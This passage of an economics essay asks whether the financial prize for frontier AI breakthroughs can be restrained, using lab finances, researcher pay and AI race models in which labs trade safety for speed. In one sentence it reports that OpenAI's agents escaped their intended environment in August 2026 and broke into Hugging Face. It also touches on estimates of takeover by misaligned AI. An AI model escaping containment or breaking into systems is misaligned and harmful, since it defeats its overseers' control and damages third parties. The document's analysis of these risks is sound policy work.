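# Restraining the financial rewards for AI breakthroughs: whether a society can do it and what it would take

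## What are the financial rewards for an AI breakthrough, and what would restraining them mean?

A small number of companies and institutes, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These frontier labs spend heavily on research because the lab that takes the lead can expect large revenues, and its owners and staff can expect to become rich. Restraining the rewards would mean limiting, replacing or sharing what people earn by making a breakthrough first. Could a society decide that nobody should grow very rich by being first with an AI idea, and would people still produce such ideas if it did?

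Much depends on who collects the money at present, and for what.

### Who gets paid

The finances of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are unusually well documented because it had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public for the first time, on November 19, 2026. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one, and it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure.

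So the reward at this stage is mostly share value, meaning what investors will pay today for profits they expect later. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives a lower value of $1.27 trillion at the close of the first day, even though the share price had risen to $97.17. The two figures imply different share counts (roughly 18 billion and 13 billion), and the larger count probably includes options and notes not yet converted into shares. An unnamed source valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $1.25 trillion in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

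Only part of this is a prize for winning, meaning the extra value a lab gains from commercial leadership beyond what it would earn as one good supplier among several. Nobody publishes a figure for that prize. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor of AI and management science at Oxford whom Cameron quotes, thinks Anthropic must now grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If he is right, the prize makes up a good part of the $1.5 trillion, and a lab that merely kept pace would be worth a lot less.

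The money is spread widely but unevenly within the company. Fore estimates that employees held $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. The typical employee holds less than this average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 staff hold more than $10 million and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder has about 240 million shares. At the offer price, each co-founder's shares are worth about $19.9 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of this wealth.

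The founders' and staff's holdings together come to about a quarter of $1.5 trillion. Most of the rest presumably belongs to investors. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's venture capital firm, invested $435 million in Anthropic, and Cameron values that stake at around $7 billion. A policy that restrained only researchers' earnings would therefore miss most of the reward.

Researchers can also get rich on pay alone. In 2025 Meta offered the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke a reported $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year, according to Axios's *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), which cited the New York Times. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models, got a package of more than $200 million. Meta also brought in Alexandr Wang as part of a $14.3 billion investment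 in his company, Scale AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of $100 million signing bonuses, but Meta's technology chief told staff that the sum was total compensation, and only for some new hires, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Top compensation had been far lower, at $500,000 in 2017 and a little over $700,000 around 2023, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

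A well-known researcher can also leave and raise money on reputation. The Chinese business writer 万 (2026) collects recent cases in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, some from press reports that deserve caution. Lin Junyang, who had led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026 and within months had a start-up that investors valued at $2 billion, although it had no revenue, product or public name. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate science and engineering, and the market value of Google's parent fell by more than a trillion yuan (very roughly $140 billion). Share prices move for many reasons in a day, but if even a tenth of that drop reflected the departures, investors valued the four people at billions of dollars each.

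Prestige is harder to quantify. The scientist who is first gets the credit, and credit brings jobs, funding and a freer choice of problems. Prestige clearly matters to some of the people involved. 万 writes that Google tried to keep Dean's group, and that the group answered that big companies have too much inertia for fundamental change. Fore writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers put money ahead of mission, and that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

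Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, sets no performance targets, expects almost no overtime and leaves researchers about half the day to explore, though staff also get stock options. Rivals still hired away several of its core researchers, one of them for a salary of around ten million yuan a year, and the report on its V4 model marks ten core researchers as departed. Such hiring shows that money moves researchers from one lab to another, but it doesn't show that their ideas depend on money. The researcher who left DeepSeek for a larger salary was already doing AI research and would probably have continued.

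### Secrecy, speed and computing power

In most accounts of invention, the reward comes from a patent. The inventor publishes the invention and in return gets the right to exclude others from using it, generally for 20 years. This suits medicines, which are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and whose copies are easy to recognise. Patents have always mattered less in other industries. In the 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield asked American firms what share of their inventions they would have abandoned without patent protection, and the share was substantial only in pharmaceuticals and chemicals.

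Patents protect AI techniques much less well than they protect drugs. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, which can include much of mathematics and software. A training method leaves little trace in the finished model, so a patent owner would struggle to show that a rival had used the method in its own data centre. Twenty years of protection is also worth little for a technique that something better may replace in two.

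Labs rely on secrecy instead. In *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, the Chinese technology outlet 智能涌现 reports that they are hiding what researchers call a "recipe": how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training route to take, and which small tricks matter. Much of it exists only in the heads of people who have watched experiments fail. The computing power for a single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than a hundred million, so a new hire who knows which experiments to skip can save more than several researchers' salaries. One headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale training.

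The same facts make the secrets hard to keep. After ByteDance hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba in 2024, it quickly made advances in models that handle images and video, and those advances became the basis of its video generator, Seedance. Some candidates describe their team's methods to a competitor during the job interview, before they have resigned. 智能涌现 compares this to chefs moving between restaurants, which keeps any one kitchen from staying ahead for long and raises the general standard of cooking. On this view, a nine-figure pay package is partly a payment for know-how that a rival already has.

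Even if secrets last only months, labs believe a lead of that length is worth a lot. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up its own AI research and a claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A lead would then compound, since the lab with the best model would also have the best tool for building the next one. The claim is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies have reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, though it is still an unusual one to make to prospective shareholders.

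Computing power is the strongest barrier to competitors, because people can't take it to a rival company the way they can take ideas. In an August 2026 post, which Kahn (2026) summarises in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Amodei argued that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models take so much computing power to train and serve. He added that open models only partly change this. Anyone may download an open-weight model's trained parameters, but running the model still takes hardware. Amodei leads one of the companies that benefit from this concentration, and he was responding to an accusation that he wanted rules that shut competitors out. Still, the spending commitments of $895 billion suggest that the company believes his argument.

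### How much rests on a single idea

The financial rewards of an AI idea do not necessarily go to whoever has it first. The most important idea in the field is the transformer, which eight Google researchers introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. This design lets a model relate every word in a passage to every other word at once instead of working through the passage in order. Google obtained a patent on it, but OpenAI still built its GPT models on the published design and used them to make the first mass-market chatbot. Nearly every other frontier lab eventually built on the transformer too.

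The researchers who developed the transformer had no prospect of a trillion-dollar share offering, and their employer, Google, gave the idea away. This is only one case, and a favourable one, because Google had advertising profits to pay for open research and few people in 2017 foresaw what the transformer would be worth.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from bigger computers. The researchers fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The transformer alone was worth almost two years of ordinary progress in methods. Growth in computing power contributed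 even more than better methods did.

A 2025 study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, complicates the division. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues started from the earlier estimate that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. They then removed well-known improvements one at a time from small models to measure each one's effect. Those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature for less than another tenfold. They found most of the missing gain only when they compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at increasing scale, because the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. In all, they could account for a gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the move to the transformer.

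A single idea mattered enormously, more than the 2024 study implied, but it was worth that much only to someone who could run it on a very large scale, who need not have been its author. The rewards in AI now go mainly to whoever is first to combine known ideas, unwritten know-how and a great deal of hardware. Restraining those rewards would not necessarily take money away from the people who have ideas.

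### What an innovation is worth to everyone else

Whether cutting the rewards would be a mistake depends on how they compare with the benefits to society. Economists distinguish an innovation's private return, which is what it earns its maker, from its social return, which is what it is worth to everyone, including its maker. The two differ because of spillovers and business stealing. Spillovers are benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it, such as customers who get a better product for the same price or rivals who learn the method. Business stealing is the part of the innovator's gain that comes at rivals' expense and adds nothing to society's total.

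Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a new training method and earns $150 million from it, $90 million of which is profit that rivals used to make. The table shows two versions of this example that differ only in how much other people benefit.

| Millions of dollars | Large spillover | Small spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | 100 | 100 |
| Private return | 150 | 150 |
| Part of it taken from rivals | 90 | 90 |
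| Spillover to customers and other firms | 200 | 20 |
| Social return | 260 | 80 |

The social return is the private return, minus what the lab took from rivals, plus the spillover. The lab's return is the same in both columns, but society gets back $260 million on the $100 million spent when the spillover is large, and loses $20 million when it is small. Suppose the lab had expected to earn only $90 million, all of it from rivals. It would have dropped the project even if the spillover were large, and the research would still have been worth $200 million to society. Lower rewards can therefore prevent both good and wasteful research, and the lab's accounts do not show which kind a project is.

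For the economy as a whole, the evidence favours a large spillover from innovators to buyers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American businesses kept about 2.2% of the gain from rising productivity between 1948 and 2001 as extra profit instead of passing it on to buyers through lower prices. Innovators kept roughly 7% of the gain at first, and competition reduced that share by about a fifth each year. The estimate covers productivity growth from every source, including public science and good management, so it may understate what a company keeps from its own research.

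Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated spillovers from business stealing in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They used the fields in which American firms held patents to measure how close the firms were in technology, and the products they sold to measure how close they were in the market. A firm became more productive when its technological neighbours did more research, but lost value when its product rivals did. The spillovers were much larger than the business stealing, so the social return to research was about 55% a year, compared with a private return of about 21%.

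Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers took a simpler route in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). Imagine that a country stops all research for one year and loses that year's growth for good. Let *g* be the growth rate that research produces, *r* the rate at which people discount the future, and *s* the share of national income that goes to research. The benefit per dollar of research is then

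(*g* / *r*) / *s*

With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of income, this gives about $13 for each dollar spent on research. Jones and Summers then allowed for delays and for the equipment that new ideas need before they become useful, and found it hard to get the figure below $4.

Taken at face value, these results count against restraining rewards, because they imply that innovators already receive too little and that society should pay them more. AI shows some sign of the same pattern. According to Nolan, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, and its customers kept the difference.

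But the estimates don't apply straightforwardly to frontier labs. Jones and Summers calculated an average return over all research, while a tax or a cap would remove the least rewarding projects. When several labs spend billions to reach the same result a few weeks apart, the marginal return may be very low. Frontier labs also use similar technology and compete in the same market, so both the spillovers and the business stealing are probably strong. None of the three estimates subtracts anything for the risk of catastrophe that one lab's speed imposes on everyone.

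The size of the valuations is a reason to doubt that the historical averages apply to AI. If Anthropic's owners kept only Nordhaus's 2.2% of the value they create, the company would have to bring the world about $68 trillion of benefits, more than twice the annual output of the United States, to justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This comparison is crude because part of the valuation is an ordinary return on investors' capital. Perhaps investors do expect benefits on that scale. It seems at least as likely that they expect the winner to keep a much larger share than innovators usually have, or to take much of its gain from the losers. Either way, a society could cut the reward further than the historical averages suggest before useful research stopped.

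### Four ways to restrain the reward

A government could shrink the reward with a windfall tax or cap on profits above a high threshold. It could also replace the reward by funding research directly or paying cash prizes for results, so that researchers no longer depend on winning a market. Labs could publish their methods or release open-weight models, so that the first to make a breakthrough would have little to sell that others lacked. Or they could agree to a common rule that limits the pace of research for every lab, so that none could gain much by rushing.

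## Do large rewards make AI companies move too fast?

None of these policies would be worth adopting if the present rewards already produced research at about the right speed. Economists have long had a reason to doubt that they do, because each company competing for the same prize counts what it might win and ignores what its rivals lose. Together, the companies can spend too much and move too fast. An AI lab in a hurry might also build something that harms everybody.

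### Several companies, one prize

Most of the theory comes from work on races for a patent. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined a number of identical firms that each pay for research at the outset. The money buys a chance of success in any given year, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm's expected profit is

*W* × *h* / (*h* + *a* + *r*) − *x*

Here *W* is the prize's value on the day someone wins it, *x* is the firm's spending, *h* is the yearly rate of success that this spending produces, *a* is the combined yearly rate of success of all its rivals, and *r* is the firm's discount rate. Each new rival raises *a*, which makes it more likely that another firm wins first.

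As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth $1 billion and the discount rate is 5% a year. A lab can enter the race by spending $200 million, and if it worked alone, it would take five years on average to succeed.

| Labs in the race | Average wait | One lab's expected winnings ($ million) | All labs' expected winnings | All labs' spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 800 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
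| 2 | 2.5 years | 444 | 889 | 400 | 489 |
| 3 | 20 months | 308 | 923 | 600 | 323 |
| 4 | 15 months | 235 | 941 | 800 | 141 |
| 5 | 12 months | 190 | 952 | 1,000 | −48 |

Four labs enter, because the fourth expects to win $235 million for the $200 million it spends, while a fifth would expect only $190 million. But the fourth lab brings the discovery forward by just five months, which adds $18 million to what the labs expect to win as a group. The other $217 million of its expected winnings would otherwise have gone to the other three labs, an effect economists call business stealing.

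In Loury's model, firms also choose how much to spend on research. For any given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for all of them jointly, and too many firms enter. Each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the first success still comes sooner. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society. They also found that firms may do their research too fast and still take too few scientific risks, such as trying an approach that will probably fail.

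The table assumes that the discovery is worth no more to society as a whole than to the winner. If it is worth $5 billion to society, adding a second lab is worthwhile because finishing two and a half years sooner is worth $444 million, but adding a third isn't. At $10 billion, a third lab is also worthwhile, but a fourth still isn't. If innovators keep only 2.2% of the gains, as Nordhaus estimated, the discovery is worth about $45 billion to society, and seven labs would be best for society instead of four.

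The same race can be wasteful or too small, depending on how much of the value the winner keeps. In another model, from Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the number of firms doesn't affect the amount of research, and the market does less of it than society would want. Gilbert surveyed this literature in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) and concluded that different models of competition and innovation are right for different markets, and that the skill lies in knowing which one applies. He found little evidence that monopolies are better at creating new products and some evidence that competitive industries are. One reason is that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product, because it partly replaces sales of the old one.

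The purely financial case that AI labs move too fast is unproven. If investors are right that the leading lab will keep far more than 2.2% of the value it creates, some of the spending is probably wasted, but nobody has measured how much. The overall case is much stronger if moving fast is itself dangerous.

### Cutting safety to arrive first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of such a danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and *m* and chooses a safety level *s* between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and that AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

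A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" toward its rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a commercial lab, *e* would depend largely on the size of the financial reward for winning.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of the *n* teams lowers its safety slightly, each unit of safety it gives up adds 1/*m* to its chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

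*s* = *m* / (*e* × *n*)

If the right-hand side is one or more, the teams take every precaution. With *m* and *e* both at one, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving *e* eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. In this model, therefore, a smaller gap between winning and losing greatly reduces the chance of disaster, and so does a smaller number of teams.

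A less obvious danger is that teams may know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because the leading team cuts its precautions when it can see a rival close behind. This is a concern for AI, where labs publish test scores with nearly every new model.

The model assumes that somebody always builds the AI and that hurrying does harm only through the precautions the winner skips. It leaves out the possibility that taking longer and learning more could make the outcome safer, so it can't show whether the whole field should slow down.

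### When a lab would accept another month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models the speed of AI development at several labs during what he calls the takeoff period. This period runs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, so each lab chooses only its research share, the fraction of computing power that goes into making models more capable.

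In the model, a lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% reaches the end of the period in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is limited because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a slower lab has more of it at each later stage.

Throughout the period, there is some risk that the AI fails disastrously or that people lose control of it. Gan divides this risk into two parts. Keeping a capable model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each step up in capability. A year of safety research cuts both risks at every later stage to about 36% of what they would have been. Delay therefore adds months of exposure but allows more safety research before each stage.

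Gan adds up the risk over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, *H*, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. A hazard of 1.39, for example, means a probability of 75%. The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay lowers *H*, and Gan writes a reduction of 0.01 as 1%. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, *V* would be negative in his calibration and nobody would have reason to slow down. The results from this point on are therefore doubtful if safety research achieves little without stronger models to study.

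The lab's decision also depends on four other quantities:

- *N* is the number of labs, which are all alike.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting the same money a month later.
- *k* measures how much a head start helps. A lead of one month raises a lab's odds of winning the prize, against any one rival, by a fraction of roughly *k*.
- *p* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The rest is what they would be worth without winning.

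A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake, so a lab that moves fast endangers everyone but bears only part of the harm.

Consider one lab that could finish a month later. Because it causes only 1/*N* of the industry's danger, its delay lowers the total by *V*/*N*. The delay costs it *r* in waiting, and it also costs some chance of the prize. With three labs and *k* at 0.075, a month's delay lowers the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points from one in three. If *p* is one half, the prize is worth 1.5 times everything the lab expects to end up with, so the lost chance is worth 2.5% of its stake. In general this loss is *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*. The lab accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as both costs together, and multiplying through by *N* gives

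*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

Now suppose that a common rule delays every lab by the same month. The full reduction *V* counts, nobody falls behind anybody else, and the only cost is the wait:

*V* ≥ *r*

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *k* of 0.075 and *p* of 0.5. The racing lab's hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, against 0.25% under the common rule. A racing lab would therefore refuse a delay that removed 8% of the hazard, though the labs as a group would accept one that removed a thirtieth as much. Of the 8.3%, 0.25% comes from impatience, 0.5% from each lab bearing only a third of the danger it causes, and 7.5% from the prize.

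The assumed prize isn't outlandish. With a *p* of one half, the winner ends up worth four times as much as each loser. With a *k* of 0.075, a lab a full year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time. Taxing the winner would reduce *p*, and publishing every finding instantly would make a lead impossible.

### How much slower a common rule would be

Gan worked out what three labs would do under these assumptions, and then changed the rules and the number of labs.

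| | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

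Even if the labs cared only about their own interests, they would be better off under the common rule, because a catastrophe would destroy their stakes too.

In the model, research continues even when its share of computing power falls to 0.06%, because computing power that doubles every six months grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, a 0.06% share is more than three times the computing power that a 50% share was at the start. But it is hard to believe that investors would pay for such growth while labs did almost no research, or that there would be enough chips and electricity. The version that limits the delay to a year seems a better guide to what a government might try, and its benefit is much smaller.

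How much of the problem the prize for speed causes depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the prize, while leaving the labs otherwise free, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 points that the common rule achieves, or 91%. If Gan instead keeps the prize and makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the labs choose a research share of 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the prize after that achieves only 39% of the 69 points. Averaging the two orders puts the prize's share at about 65%.

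The effects of large rewards and of bearing only part of the danger multiply each other. A lab that bears only a third of the danger it creates needs only a third as much reward to justify speeding up. Either a smaller reward or full responsibility for the danger would slow the labs a great deal, but doing both would slow them by less than the two effects added together.

These numbers describe an imagined scenario. Gan took the main ones from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress. That document gives the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies "for the sake of example", and describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain.

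The estimate of the contest's strength is even weaker, because Gan never observed it. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, calculated that *V* would be 8.3% a month at that speed, and set *k* at whatever value would make such labs unwilling to slow down. He therefore attributed to the prize all the haste that the discount rate and the shared hazard can't explain. Real labs may have other reasons to hurry. Their leaders may think the danger is much smaller than 75%, or may want the revenue that better AI models bring in along the way, which Gan's model leaves out.

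That inference depends heavily on the assumed danger. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The value of a month then falls to 1.7%, still about seven times the common rule's hurdle, and the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. But subtracting the 0.75% unrelated to the prize leaves only about 1% a month that the prize could account for, down from 7.5%. Removing the prize first now closes 69% of the gap, removing it second closes 20%, and the average is 44%. On these numbers the prize is still important but no longer the main cause.

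Gan's calculation also omits the effects on customers. Under a common rule, they would get more computing power because the labs would use less of it for research, but they would wait years longer for better models. He also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone other than the labs. Leaving out customers makes the common rule too slow for society, while leaving out the wider harm makes it too fast.

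Safety requirements alone help less than they seem to. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs in the model would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for their customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Making the work safer also makes it less dangerous to hurry. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised in September 2026 to set up safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone goes, so a lab still has as much to gain from being first.

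### Racing for something that isn't worth having

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources. In this model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the pool, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

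Adding labs to Gan's model has a similar effect. The hurdle for a month's delay is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each lab bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that extra labs don't themselves add to the danger. When Gan instead gives every lab its own fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five labs.

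Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI if the market is smaller than this, but if it is larger, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. To see how that could be sensible, suppose that AGI has an even chance of ending in disaster, that a disaster costs every firm 100 no matter who caused it, and that the winning firm gains 60 if all goes well. On average, the winner loses 20 and every other firm loses 50. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the one that does. "They may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches.

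*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with different mathematics, and calls the conditions that produce this outcome the "suicide region". In that region, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect what a firm does, because the firm would suffer it either way. Gan's result is less extreme, since his labs do respond to danger because a lab that slows down makes the world a little safer. The most important disagreement between the models is probably how much a real lab's restraint would reduce the total risk. Even a pause doesn't always require a rule, because in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms may both hold back.

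Armstrong and his colleagues recommended that AI teams merge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that consolidation can help in some conditions. They also found that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but can make it safer or more dangerous depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, more computing power may leave room for safety as well as speed. A government that limited computing power without considering the number of companies could therefore make AGI more dangerous.

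But fewer companies would also mean less of the price competition that has served Anthropic's customers well. Mergers would also concentrate power among fewer people and perhaps fewer AI systems. *The Polarity Problem* argues that a world with several powerful, power-seeking AI systems would tend to be safer than a world with one. None of the racing models includes the safety benefit of having several systems. If that benefit is large, reducing the rewards is a better remedy than reducing the number of competitors, because it removes much of the reason to hurry and leaves the rivals in place.

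### Do the labs behave this way?

Some people at AI companies describe a race much like the one in the models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left that week, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Executives and researchers asked governments and rivals for restraint across the whole field because they didn't believe one company could safely slow down alone.

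Suspicion of this is reasonable. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, replied that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits. Bueno de Mesquita said in the interview with UChicago Harris that the companies' motives matter less than one might think. A selfish company can want a rule that binds everyone, because it would no longer have to match its rivals. That would explain support for a limit on speed, but not opposition to audits, which would have bound OpenAI's rivals too.

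The labs' behaviour doesn't completely fit the bleakest models. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. A company in the "suicide region" would not have paused. One partial pause isn't much evidence, but it suggests that labs give up some speed when the danger is clear enough, as they would in Gan's model if *V* suddenly rose.

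The American government raised a different objection. "We can't pause," said the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, "because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent accepts that the prize is driving a race. His argument implies that a rule for American labs alone would leave their most important rival unrestrained. Gan's model doesn't include foreign labs, so it can't be used to check this.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

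Whether the labs are going too fast depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. In Gan's model, the value of a month at the racing speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Hazard removed by one more month of delay |
|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.63% |
| 5% | 0.31% |

All four figures are above 0.25%, so a common rule would slow the labs down in every case, though barely in the last. By the same proportion, the labs would have no joint reason to slow down if the chance of catastrophe were below about 4%.

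That threshold is low because the only loss from delay in the model is interest at 3% a year. Suppose each month of delay also lost 1% of everything at stake, because patients, customers and everyone else would wait longer for AI's benefits. The hurdle would then be 1.25% a month, and the labs would be going too fast only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 19%. So two people who accept the model could still disagree about whether to slow down, because they have different estimates of AI's benefits or of the chance of catastrophe.

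Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of that line. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%, and a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Gan's figure assumes a takeoff at full speed, so it should be higher than estimates that allow for slower progress or none, but nobody can say how much higher.

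A low estimate of the chance of catastrophe also means that restraining the reward could achieve less. Even with no prize, each of three labs bears only a third of the danger it causes, and won't accept a month's delay that removes less than 0.75% of hazard. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, a month's delay removes only 0.63%. In the model, the prize stops mattering to the assumed 50% research share once the chance falls to about 12%. Below that, the labs would race at least as hard as they do now even without a prize. To slow them down, a society would have to limit their speed directly or make them bear more of the danger.

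## How much research is lost when inventors earn less?

A smaller prize would slow the race in most of these models, but it could also discourage research that people would miss. Economists express the loss as an elasticity of innovation, which is the percentage change in research output when its after-tax reward changes by one percent. The effect of a larger change compounds:

research after ÷ research before = (new reward ÷ old reward)<sup>elasticity</sup>

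If the elasticity is 0.5, for example, inventors who keep half as much as before produce 29% less. If it is zero, they produce the same amount as before.

Nobody has measured how much research is lost when AI researchers earn less. The best evidence is about professors and patent holders, whose rewards governments and universities have changed for their own reasons.

### Professors who lost their rights

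Until 2003, Norwegian university researchers owned their inventions outright. A reform that year gave ownership to the universities and typically left the researcher a third of the income, an arrangement much like that at American universities. *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (Hvide and Jones, 2018) studies the reform's effects using records of Norwegian workers, firms and patents. It compares university researchers with people outside the universities, including others with doctorates, whose rights had not changed.

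University researchers started about 50% fewer companies and took out about 50% fewer patents. If the loss of income caused the whole decline, the elasticity is about 0.63, meaning that cutting someone's share to a third halves their output. The quality of the remaining start-ups and patents also fell, which is a bad sign because dropping only the weakest projects would have raised the average.

When Hvide and Jones surveyed the researchers, most gave the reform as the reason. Jones told the American Economic Association that their answers amounted to "You took away most of my rights."

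But the professors lost control as well as income. Someone who can no longer decide whether to start a company may not bother trying, even if the money is good. Some researchers may also have let an outside partner patent their work. Start-ups and patents measure how much research reaches the market, not how much research people do. Jones warned against concluding that professors should get all their rights back, since research with no commercial value can be the basis for later discoveries.

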